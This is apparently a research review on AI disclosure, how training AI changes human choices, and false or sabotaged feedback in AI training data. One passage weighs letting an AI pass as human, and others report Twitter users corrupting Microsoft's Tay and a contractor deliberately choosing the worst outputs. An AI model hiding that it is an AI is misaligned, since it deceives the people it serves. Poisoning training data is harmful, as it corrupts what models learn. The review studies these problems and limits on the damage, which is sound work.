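Participants delegated to ChatGPT slightly less often when their partner would know about it (38 per cent against 41 per cent), which suggests that some expected a penalty for using it openly. People who had used ChatGPT before reacted about as badly as those who had not. Openly involving ChatGPT still raised average earnings in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, because it always cooperated in these games and this outweighed the drop in human cooperation.

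### Learning to choose an AI

Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment never saw the results of one game before playing the next, so they couldn't learn whether their suspicions were justified. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave people that chance in three experiments with 975 participants.

In each round, a participant called the selector had 10 points and could keep them or invest them in one of two candidates. Invested points tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question. In most groups, half of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Selectors met a new pair in each round, so they could learn what bots and people were generally like but could not build a relationship with one candidate.

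The bots were better partners than the people, returning an average of 19.1 points in the first experiment compared with 11.4. They also wrote much longer messages, so a selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds that included one. But selectors were not told which candidates were bots, and they did not notice that the longer messages tended to come from them. As a result, they attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's selfishness to bots.

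| Label | Stage | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | First experiment, all rounds | 41% | 45% |
| Shown | Second experiment, first two rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Shown | Second experiment, second half | 54% | 39% |
| Hidden | Third experiment, second half | 50% | 41% |

Disclosure made selectors less likely to choose bots in the first two rounds, even though they did not expect bots to return less than people. As selectors saw the results, they learned that bots returned more, and by the second half of the game they preferred bots. Both differences in the second experiment were only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.045), but the same pattern appeared in the third, which lasted 18 rounds instead of ten.

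The third experiment also showed that people can come to prefer bots even when they aren't labelled, if they play for long enough. But selectors increasingly kept their points instead of investing them when the label was hidden, whereas they moved their investments to the bots when it was shown. In the long run, disclosure therefore helped both the bots and the people who chose them.

*Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) also found that trust in AI can grow. Participants trusted an AI and a person about equally at the start of a repeated trust game, but later they invested more in the AI and were more willing to keep investing after it let them down.

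Disclosure may keep putting an AI at a disadvantage until people see that it is a better partner than the alternative. This could explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier ones. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people had 50 rounds to get used to a cooperative bot but never overcame their bias. Each had only one partner, so they could not compare a bot with a person. In the bargaining experiment, the gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds, perhaps because the supposed AIs were people and played no better than anyone else.

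Preferring an AI partner is also different from treating it fairly. Selectors invested in bots because it was profitable, and they had no way to cheat a bot after investing.

### The case for hiding the label

If disclosure reduces cooperation, a company might want its AI to pass as a person. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider when this could be acceptable. A bot can't ask each person for permission to hide what it is without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury can't be prejudiced by a musician's sex. They note that the screen makes the choice fairer to people, whereas hiding a bot may improve efficiency but deny the people it deceives the respect they are owed.

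In Nature Middle East (2019), a researcher named Mittelstadt, commenting on the experiment, hoped that people would have a right to know whether they are interacting with an AI in most situations, and at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

Hiding the label does not always work, although the argument for hiding it also assumes that it does. In Jiang and colleagues' first experiment, selectors in groups with hidden bots made the most profitable choice in 57 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent in all-human groups. The bots were more generous than the people, but selectors couldn't tell them apart. Selectors also came to expect more from people than people gave. A customer who mistakes an endlessly patient bot for a human might likewise become less tolerant of real employees.

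### What European law requires

In the European Union, companies mostly can no longer choose whether to disclose that a partner is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) that a later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed only certain duties under the Article. According to the accounting firm EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rules on AI-generated content, which are separate from the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

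The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law and what it expects of providers. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction at the latest. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". An AI agent that books, buys or negotiates must also disclose whom it is acting for.

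The EU AI Act's disclosure requirement does not apply when it is obvious that the system is an AI, or when the law authorises its use to detect or investigate crimes. The European Commission interprets "obvious" narrowly, to mean that an average user would have almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify, but a chatbot on an ordinary helpdesk does not. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so experimenters can still study how people behave when they don't know they are talking to an AI.

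A refund chatbot in the EU would therefore have to identify itself. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the guidelines list complaints handling among the riskier settings where providers will probably need to give reminders. They also warn against giving so many notices that people start to ignore them.

Companies have to disclose that a partner is an AI, so they need ways to do so without losing people's cooperation. Dvorak and colleagues suggest giving people reasons to trust the system, such as independent testing. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that it may help to show people how the system has behaved. Naming the person behind an AI agent, as the guidelines require, might also help. Describing the AI as a delegate made little measurable difference in the bargaining experiment, but that description did not identify anyone, so a real name might have more effect.

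None of these experiments tested whether people told an AI the truth, so they don't show whether labelling a refund chatbot as an AI would lead customers to make more false claims.

### Telling people that an AI learns from them

People can know that a partner is an AI without knowing that it learns from their behaviour. A customer who reads the notice "You are chatting with an AI" doesn't learn from it whether the company will use the conversation to train the chatbot. Article 50 requires this notice, and the guidelines treat the information that data protection law requires separately.

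Experiments on disclosure have mostly not tested whether people behave differently when they know an AI will learn from them. Godazgar and colleagues told participants that the AI players had learned from human gameplay, but not that their own choices would train an AI. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues left the effect of describing a bot's ability to learn for future research. A person who expects an AI to learn from them has an added reason to behave well, or to mislead it, because their choices may affect how it later treats other people.

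## Do people act differently when an AI learns from them?

People often choose differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices, and they may choose more fairly or more selfishly. In bargaining experiments, people gave up small amounts of money in ways that would teach an AI to make fair offers. In other experiments, people who supplied only part of an algorithm's training data chose more selfishly than people who supplied all of it. Few of these people were lying, but their choices could still mislead a system that treats them as ordinary behaviour.

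### What training assumes

Developers who train a system on human choices usually treat those choices as a sample of what people would have chosen anyway. If 60 per cent of labellers prefer the shorter of two answers, the developer assumes that about 60 per cent of similar people would prefer it in everyday use.

Recommender systems pick songs, videos or products for people based on their past behaviour. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) write in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* that designers of these systems typically assume a user's reaction to a song depends on the song and not on the algorithm that picked it. This assumption can be wrong even if nobody lies. Someone who learns that a music service counts every "like" may start pressing the button more often, although their taste hasn't changed.

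### Rejecting unfair offers

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested the assumption with the Ultimatum Game, in which rejecting a proposed division leaves both players with nothing. Each participant responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, half from people and half from an AI. The proposals gave the participant $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. Someone who cared only about money would accept every proposal, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total.

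In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their responses would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. In every round, these people saw a reminder, a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". Another 103 people played without any mention of training. The people training the AI rejected more unfair offers than the other group did (p = 0.01) but about as many fair ones. They responded to people and to the AI in much the same way.

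These participants had a selfish reason to reject unfair offers, because an AI that learned to be fair would pay them more in the later session. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told 107 people that they would never meet the AI they were training, but that other participants would. This group also rejected unfair offers more often than people who weren't training an AI, and about as often as the 127 people who expected to meet it (p = 0.69).

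Treiman and colleagues graph the rejection rates for each offer but do not report the numbers. Their test statistics imply that training an AI lowered acceptance of unfair offers by roughly a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and by 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. In the second experiment, people training an AI also rejected more fair offers, apparently because they were less willing to accept $4.

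Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. The researchers picked one round at random and paid each participant 5 per cent of what they had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was picked. If every amount appeared equally often, someone who rejected all the unfair offers lost about five cents on average compared with someone who accepted them all. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake.

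The webcam picture also makes the results harder to interpret, because people may stand up for fairness more when they feel watched, and the comparison group saw no webcam. Feeling watched might also explain why it made no difference whether people would meet the AI. Showing both groups the webcam but mentioning training to only one would separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing that the AI is being trained.

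Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same pattern across five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. People changed their behaviour whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers interpret this as a habit, though some participants may have wanted to be consistent. Either way, a developer who wants to know how people ordinarily behave would be safer asking new people than asking the same people again after training ends.

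### Intuition or calculation?

The researchers did not ask participants why they rejected the offers. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis news article about the five studies, Kool says participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out."

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined this more closely in three experiments. In the earlier studies, the AI was learning to make offers, so people who rejected unfair ones were standing up for fairness and, in some groups, also improving their own prospects. In the new experiments, the AI was learning how to respond to offers that either the participant or other people would make in a later session.

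This reversed the selfish strategy for people who would later make offers to the AI. Suppose a participant is offered $2 out of $10. Accepting earns $2 now and also teaches the AI to accept $2, so the participant could later propose to keep $8. Rejecting the offer forfeits the $2 and may reduce later earnings. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

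The result is good evidence that people weren't carefully maximising their earnings. It is weaker evidence that they decided without much thought, because someone could work out that rejecting an offer would cost them money and still decide that an AI ought to refuse unfair treatment. A more direct test would compare people who must answer within a few seconds with people who must wait before answering.

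### Sharing responsibility for an algorithm

People who reject an unfair offer also punish whoever made it, which may be satisfying in itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) removed this motive by using dictator games, where there is no offer to reject. Students in Frankfurt first earned points by doing tedious tasks. The researchers then paired them anonymously, and one member of each pair chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points.

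An algorithm trained on those 30 choices predicted what the chooser would do in a new game. The researchers paid the pair according to both the prediction and one randomly selected choice from the 30, so the prediction mattered as much to the pair's earnings as all 30 choices together. In a companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) varied how much of the training data each chooser supplied.

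All the choosers knew they were training an algorithm, so the experiments show how people respond to different consequences of training, but not whether training itself changes their behaviour. The table combines the results of the two papers and counts a choice as selfish if it was at least as good for the chooser as the alternative.

| What the chooser's data did | Choosers | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
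| Trained the algorithm alone, for the chooser's own pair | 34 | 70% |
| Trained the algorithm alone, for a different pair | 30 | 71% |
| Supplied half the data, for the chooser's own pair and another | 34 | 77% |
| Supplied 1% of the data, for the chooser's own pair | 29 | 79% |
| Also helped train an algorithm for a future pair | 34 | 71% |
| Same, and the chooser would get half of the future chooser's pay | 30 | 73% |
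| Same, but the chooser might get half of the future receiver's pay instead | 31 | 59% |

Telling choosers that their data would also affect a future pair made no significant difference. They became less selfish only when they had a 50 per cent chance of getting a share of the future receiver's earnings instead of the future chooser's (59 per cent against 73 per cent, p < 0.001). Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people choose fairer rules when they don't know what position they will hold under them.

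Part of this change could be self-interest, since the choosers might have ended up with the receiver's share. The researchers calculated that a purely selfish person would act as if the receiver's money had a weight of 0.1 and their own 0.9. The estimated weight on the receiver's money was higher than among choosers who faced no such risk, by 0.29 when the chooser had less than the receiver and by 0.16 when the chooser had more. The first increase is clearly larger than self-interest predicts, but self-interest and chance together could explain the second.

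Choosers were more selfish when they shared responsibility for the algorithm. Those who supplied 1 per cent of the data chose selfishly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those who supplied all of it (p = 0.025). The gap was wider in games where one player could gain only at the other's expense (80 versus 66 per cent).

Choosers who supplied less data also had less influence over their own later pay, which might also explain the change in their behaviour. To check this, the researchers had some choosers train an algorithm that decided only for a different pair. These choosers had no influence over their own later pay but full responsibility for someone else's, and they were about as selfish as those who trained an algorithm for themselves. This suggests that shared responsibility, rather than weaker incentives, made the others more selfish. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval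 (2025) add that algorithms trained under shared responsibility also favoured selfish decisions, so the change in behaviour affected what the algorithms learned.

The evidence on shared responsibility is suggestive but not strong. Each group had only about 30 choosers, and both comparisons use the same group of 34 sole trainers. If those students were unusually generous, both gaps would look too large, although the similar result for people who trained an algorithm for a different pair makes this less likely. Oddly, supplying half the data had almost the same effect as supplying 1 per cent. Perhaps sharing responsibility with even one other person gives people enough of an excuse to be less generous.

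A labeller who works on a large language model is usually one of many, so shared responsibility might affect their work too. But labellers don't usually divide money with anyone. Their closest equivalent to a selfish choice might be clicking without reading, which these experiments did not measure.

In the Ultimatum Game, people gave up money to train an AI that only strangers would meet, but the Frankfurt students did not become more generous when their data affected strangers. One likely reason is that rejecting an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents, while the Frankfurt students earned about €13 on average and could lose a meaningful part of that by being generous. The comparisons also differed, because Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who weren't, while everyone in the Frankfurt study was training one.

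### Steering recommendations

People who use a recommender system have a more personal reason to think about what it learns, because it decides what they will see next. Cen and colleagues distinguish a naive user, who does whatever is most enjoyable now, from a strategic user, who considers the total over time:

total enjoyment = enjoyment now + enjoyment of everything recommended later

Suppose a user would get 3 units of enjoyment from watching a cat video and none from skipping it. If they watch it, they expect the next ten videos to be about cats too, each worth 1 unit. If they skip it, they expect a more varied ten, each worth 2. A naive user considers only the current video and watches it. A strategic user skips it because skipping gives a total of 20 units, compared with 13 for watching. The system may then infer that the strategic user doesn't like cat videos.

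Cen and colleagues tested whether people behave this way by building a music player and recruiting 750 people, 657 of whom were in the final sample. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group received no such information. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so better recommendations for one group could not explain any differences in behavior.

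Participants who thought that likes and dislikes mattered most used them 1.9 times as much as those who thought that listening time mattered most. Some may have taken the message as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The researchers also told half of all participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. The two halves behaved differently on almost every measure. This difference is harder to explain by hints, because neither description told people which buttons to use.

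Nearly half of the participants said they tried to influence recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't see too many similar ones, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. The true share could be lower, because the survey question gave examples of such behavior, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

Only some of this behaviour is false feedback. Someone who presses "like" on more songs because they know the service learns from it may be reporting their taste more fully. Someone who presses "dislike" on a song they enjoy, so that the service won't play too many similar ones, is misreporting strategically. Giving no feedback on a favourite song falls in between, because the user has not reported anything false, but the system may still treat this as a lack of interest.

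### Teaching an AI what people should do

Participants who rejected more unfair offers while training an AI may have been teaching it sincerely. They may have been showing how they thought people should respond, or how they wanted the AI to behave, even if they would have accepted the same offers in an ordinary game. Such a response would be false if the developer had asked what they would normally do, but not if the developer had asked what the AI should learn.

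In their 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues told participants that their responses would train an AI but not how it would learn from them. Participants couldn't tell whether it was learning to make fair offers or to keep as much money as possible, so it would be unfair to call their responses dishonest.

Sincere teaching can still mislead a system that treats it as ordinary behaviour. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an AI must offer someone either $3 or $4 out of $10. Its goal is to keep as much as possible, and it gets nothing if the person refuses.

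| | Offer of $3 | Offer of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who ordinarily accept | 80% | 90% |
| People who accept while training the AI | 65% | 90% |
| What the AI would really earn on average | $5.60 | $5.40 |
| What the AI expects to earn after training | $4.55 | $5.40 |

The AI estimates that 35 per cent of people reject an offer of $3, when only 20 per cent ordinarily do. It therefore offers $4, although it would earn slightly more by offering $3. A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula would make the same mistake, estimating the difference in reward between accepting and rejecting $3 at about 0.6, when ordinary behaviour implies about 1.4. Collecting more responses from people who know they are training the AI would only make the estimated rejection rate settle more firmly on 35 per cent.

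Whether this is a problem depends on what the AI is for. If the developer wants it to make offers that people consider fair, the training has worked, and the people who rejected $3 got the result they wanted. But if a shop used the same data to predict how many customers would turn down a partial refund, its estimate would be too high.

How people distort the feedback depends on what they want to achieve. People who want an AI to be fair may train it to be more generous than they are themselves. Others may want to make it worse. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Even people with good intentions can train an AI in conflicting ways. Treiman and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether a fair system for allocating donated kidneys should give priority to the patients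 who have waited longest, the youngest patients or the most urgent cases.

A developer therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that people always exaggerate their fairness by a fixed amount. It would be better to tell people whether to report what they would do or what they think the AI should do. The developer could also tell only a randomly chosen group that their choices will train an AI, then compare their answers with everyone else's to measure the effect.

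## How much false feedback is in real training data?

Some of the feedback that AI companies collect is false, but the public evidence does not reliably show how much. Some of the best data on ordinary users come from a chatbot that Meta put online in 2022. Researchers have estimated how many paid labellers hand in text that a language model wrote, and journalists have reported cheating at labelling companies. Most of these figures measure only something close to false feedback.

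### Why laboratory rates don't carry over

Students in Zurich reported about 23 per cent of their losing coin tosses as wins when they used an online form. Labellers may misreport their judgements at a different rate, because they have different reasons to be dishonest. A student earned two francs for each loss they reported as a win. A labeller who compares two answers usually earns the same whichever one they pick, so they earn nothing extra by choosing the worse one, but they can save time by reading neither.

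A labeller who clicks at random still picks the better answer about half the time. If a fifth of all comparisons came from random clicks, a fifth of the feedback would be false, but only about a tenth of the labels would be wrong as a result. In the coin-toss experiment, by contrast, every false report was also wrong.

Labellers also report to an employer who can review their work and dismiss them, whereas the Zurich researchers promised not to ask any questions. This probably makes labellers more careful than the students were, though it may also lead some to give the answer they think a reviewer expects. But the coin-toss task took about 15 minutes, so it can't measure how careless people become after months of similar work.

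Chatbot users differ even more from the students because they usually gain nothing from giving a thumbs up or down. They might still give a false rating for fun, out of anger, or to steer what the system does next. The laboratory results are a good reason to check for false feedback, but estimating how common it is requires measuring it in real feedback data.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues warned in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that some users might be hostile and others might not care enough to give useful feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users could give any of the bot's messages a thumbs up or down, and choose a reason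 for a thumbs down. About 31 per cent of users gave at least one rating, but they rated only about 4 per cent of the bot's messages.

Xu and colleagues report that around 30 per cent of users held "adversarial" conversations, in which they tested or tried to trick the bot, or sent it toxic messages. By their own counts, 26 per cent of conversations were adversarial. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier, a program that detects offensive messages, flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages in it.

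The researchers call this split "relatively arbitrary". A conversation of 19 messages counted as adversarial if one message was flagged, while a conversation of 20 needed two. The classifier was also unreliable. In a later test on data from the website, it scored 51 out of a possible 100, although the test was harsh because it included unsafe messages from the bot that the classifier had already missed.

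Someone who insults a chatbot doesn't necessarily rate it dishonestly. A user might goad the bot into an offensive reply and then accurately flag that reply as inappropriate. People in adversarial conversations also rated the bot less often. Their conversations contained about 29 per cent of the bot's messages but only about a fifth of the ratings.

The researchers checked the ratings by paying crowdworkers to judge whether samples of the bot's messages were good or bad. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided.

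| What the user did | Judged good, all conversations | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a thumbs up | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Gave no rating | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs down, "other" | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Thumbs down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
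| Thumbs down, "off topic" | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

A thumbs up was only a weak sign of quality, since most unrated messages were good too. A thumbs down was more informative, but the crowdworkers still considered about 49 per cent of the disliked messages good. This estimate weights each reason for disliking a message by how often users chose it.

Users in adversarial conversations seem to have rated the bot fairly sincerely. Crowdworkers agreed with these users slightly more often than with other users when they called a message off topic or nonsensical. This comparison is a little too favourable, because the bot's messages were worse overall in adversarial conversations, so even a random thumbs down was more likely to hit a bad one. But the messages these users gave a thumbs down were still much worse than the unrated ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback in these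 conversations was genuine.

### Why disagreement isn't proof of lying

Users and crowdworkers can disagree honestly. A user who just got divorced may find a joke about weddings inappropriate, while someone who reads the conversation later finds it harmless. Users may also press the wrong button, and crowdworkers may be careless, although the researchers screened them with an introductory task. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how hard it is to judge a conversation.

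A simple calculation shows how little the level of disagreement reveals about honesty. Suppose that some users gave thumbs up at random, and that the messages they happened to like were as good on average as the unrated ones. Then:

share of random thumbs up = (a − 0.897) / (a − 0.825)

Here *a* is the share of sincerely liked messages that crowdworkers would also judge good. If *a* were 1, about 59 per cent of the thumbs up would have to be random. If it were 0.9, only about 4 per cent would be. The researchers did not measure *a*, which would be hard to do without already knowing which users were sincere.

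The rate of false feedback could also be higher than the rate of disagreement. Someone who liked messages at random would have agreed with the crowdworkers more than 80 per cent of the time, because most of the messages were good.

Many bad messages also received no rating. The crowdworkers judged 1.1 per cent of the bot's messages inappropriate, about ten times the share that users flagged for that reason. A missing rating is not false feedback, but a developer who treated it as approval would misjudge most of the inappropriate messages.

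These figures describe a research chatbot from 2022 and may not apply to current products. People who visited a public demonstration may have been keener to test the chatbot's limits than people who use one for work, and less inclined to give careful ratings. Public rankings based on votes between AI models also depend on who takes part, because a coordinated group can shift the results.

### Labellers who use language models

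In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often paid workers submit text written by a language model. They repeated an older summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers had used a language model, based on workers' keystrokes and a program that looks for signs of machine-written text.

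The sample was small. Slashdot's *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI* quotes an MIT Technology Review article reporting that 44 people summarised 16 extracts from medical research papers, so the estimate amounts to about 15 to 20 people. Even with a perfect detector, a sample of 44 would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction.

The detection methods were also imperfect. Keystrokes can show that a worker pasted text, but not whether it came from a chatbot or the worker's own notes. A program that looks for machine-like writing can mistake a bland human summary for a chatbot's. Language models are also good at summarising, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for tasks the models do less well.

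Another approach is to ask people directly. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, another online research marketplace, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Asking avoids the mistakes of detection software but misses anyone who won't admit to using a model. The participants were also answering research questions, which may not be much like producing feedback for an AI company.

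Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a language model had written.

The 44 per cent is the share of researchers who suspected AI use, not the share of answers that language models wrote. A researcher who found one suspicious answer counts the same as one who found a thousand. Some of the 44 may also have been wrong. Their most common reasons for suspicion were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 researchers, and neither is proof. Only nine said that workers had told them about using AI.

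The survey could also understate the problem, because researchers can't report what they don't notice. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60 per cent had seen machine-written answers. They may be better at spotting such answers, or they may have run more studies. The respondents may also not be representative, since only 162 of the 401 people who opened the survey finished it, and those who had met the problem may have been more willing to take part.

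The survey is relevant to AI training because 58 of the 100 experienced researchers had used crowdworkers to evaluate the output of AI models, and 38 had used them to train machine-learning models. Most researchers who found suspicious answers removed them, but six of the 44 kept at least some without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI themselves to help fill in parts of the survey, which the instructions didn't forbid.

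Feedback written with a chatbot's help is false when the opinion comes from the chatbot. But a labeller who writes an honest critique and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar is still reporting what they think, even if this breaks the company's rules.

All of these estimates concern written text, but reward models learn mainly from comparisons. If a labeller asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on the one it recommends, the label looks the same as an honest one. The estimates therefore can't show how often this happens.

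### Cheating at labelling companies

News reports show that labelling companies catch people using AI. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Another contractor admitted to using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

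Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, said that when comparing outputs they either ignored the results and chose at random, or deliberately chose the worst output to sabotage the training. The random choices are false through lack of effort, and the deliberate ones are strategic misreporting. Because this is one anonymous person's account, it shows that such behaviour probably happens, but not how often.

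The contractor also wondered how much difference one person's ratings made, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The students in Frankfurt, who chose more selfishly when they supplied only part of an algorithm's training data, may have reasoned similarly. But this contractor set out to do damage, so a feeling of shared responsibility can't fully explain the behavior.

The most detailed allegations concern Scale AI, a large labelling company in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into a Scale AI project for Google that was supposed to employ experts. According to internal documents, contractors flooded the project with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and text from GPT models. Former workers said that nobody checked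 whether contractors had the required degrees, that many spammers still got paid, and that some the company caught came back by disguising their location.

A Scale AI spokesperson disputed the story, saying that it contained many inaccuracies and that the company caught and removed spam before customers received the work. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the documents are good evidence that spam entered Scale AI's system, but the reported details don't establish how much of it reached Google. Only the spam that reached Google could have affected its models.

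Counting the workers a company bans would not give a reliable rate of cheating, because the count would include honest people banned by mistake and miss cheats who were never caught. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes documents that Business Insider found, in which Scale AI labelled some contractors as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

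Sometimes the person doing the work is not the person the company hired. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people with American or European accounts hire someone in another country to do the tasks, and the two split the pay. Even if that worker labels everything sincerely, the developer has false information about who gave the labels. A developer who wants to know which of two answers a German reader would prefer may unknowingly get the opinion of someone who has never lived in Germany.

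### Pay and time pressure

Many labellers have a financial reason to rush. AFP interviewed a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. If a comparison pays 25 cents and takes three minutes to do properly, a careful labeller earns $5 an hour, while one who clicks after 30 seconds and isn't caught earns $30.

Pay can be low in richer countries too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Scale AI's platform Outlier paid workers in several countries less than the national minimum wage. Some of its British job advertisements also warned that rates might be lower while workers were being introduced to a project. Workers who earn little or nothing for reading the instructions have a reason to skim them, which could lead to both honest mistakes and false feedback. The two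 would be hard to tell apart afterwards.

The timing of payment may also matter. According to an article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, American platforms generally pay workers when they submit a task, while Chinese ones often pay only after the work has passed a check. Paying on submission rewards speed, while paying after a check gives labellers a reason to be careful but also to choose whatever they think the checker will accept. This may encourage them to hide a sincere preference for an unusual answer.

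Complaints about these conditions are not new. Fortune (2023) reported on overworked and underpaid contractors who trained Google's chatbot Bard. Google replied that raters' work was only one of several ways it improved the system. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American union CWA, lists time pressure, unpaid training and unclear evaluation among data workers' problems.

Better pay alone may not solve the problem. For *High pay, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) spoke to four people who worked for Uber's AI training business. They earned more per hour than in similar jobs, but the report describes chaotic scheduling and dismissals for unclear reasons. Workers who expect to lose the job soon whatever they do may see less reason to work carefully.

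High earnings may also motivate cheating. A former contributor to Scale AI's project for Google told Inc. that "people made so much money", which suggests that some cheated because the work was profitable and poorly checked. None of these reports compares the honesty of labellers on different rates of pay. Low pay and time pressure plausibly increase false feedback, but the size of the effect is unknown.

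| Source of feedback | Why it might be false | Best measurement | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs up and down | Fun, anger or a wish to steer the system | Crowdworkers judged 89.7% of liked messages and about 49% of disliked ones good (Xu and colleagues, 2022 data) | How much of the disagreement was insincere |
| Text that labellers write | Saving time | An estimated 33–46% of 44 workers used a language model for one task (Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023) | The share of such text in the data that companies train on |
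| Labellers' comparisons | Saving time, or sabotage | One contractor's account of choosing at random or picking the worst output (Cox, 2026) | How many labellers do this, and how often |
| Work through someone else's account | Access to better-paid work | A description of the black market, without a rate (AlgorithmWatch) | How many labels come from people the company did not hire |

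## What does false feedback do to a model, and what limits the damage?

Random false labels weaken what a reward model learns, but a similar number that all err in the same direction can reverse it. Developers therefore can't tell how much harm false feedback did from its quantity alone. They can limit the damage by changing how they train the model, whose labels they use or how they pay labellers. Most of these methods are better at catching carelessness than a bias that many labellers share.

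### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Suppose that a share p of honest labels favours answer A over answer B, and that random errors flip a share e of all labels. The share that favours A becomes:

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 90 per cent of honest labels would favour answer A over answer B, and 10 per cent of labels are flipped at random, 82 per cent of the recorded labels will favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward between the two answers shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52 (the natural logarithms of 0.9/0.1 and 0.82/0.18). The reward model predicts a weaker preference for A but still ranks it first. The ranking holds at any flip rate below one half, because random flips move every preference closer to 50 per cent but never past it.

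When labellers click without reading, about half of their clicks pick the answer they would have rejected, so the flip rate is half the share of random clicks. Collecting more labels makes up for this. When people are almost evenly split between two answers, a flip rate of 10 per cent means the developer needs about 56 per cent more comparisons to be equally certain which one they prefer.

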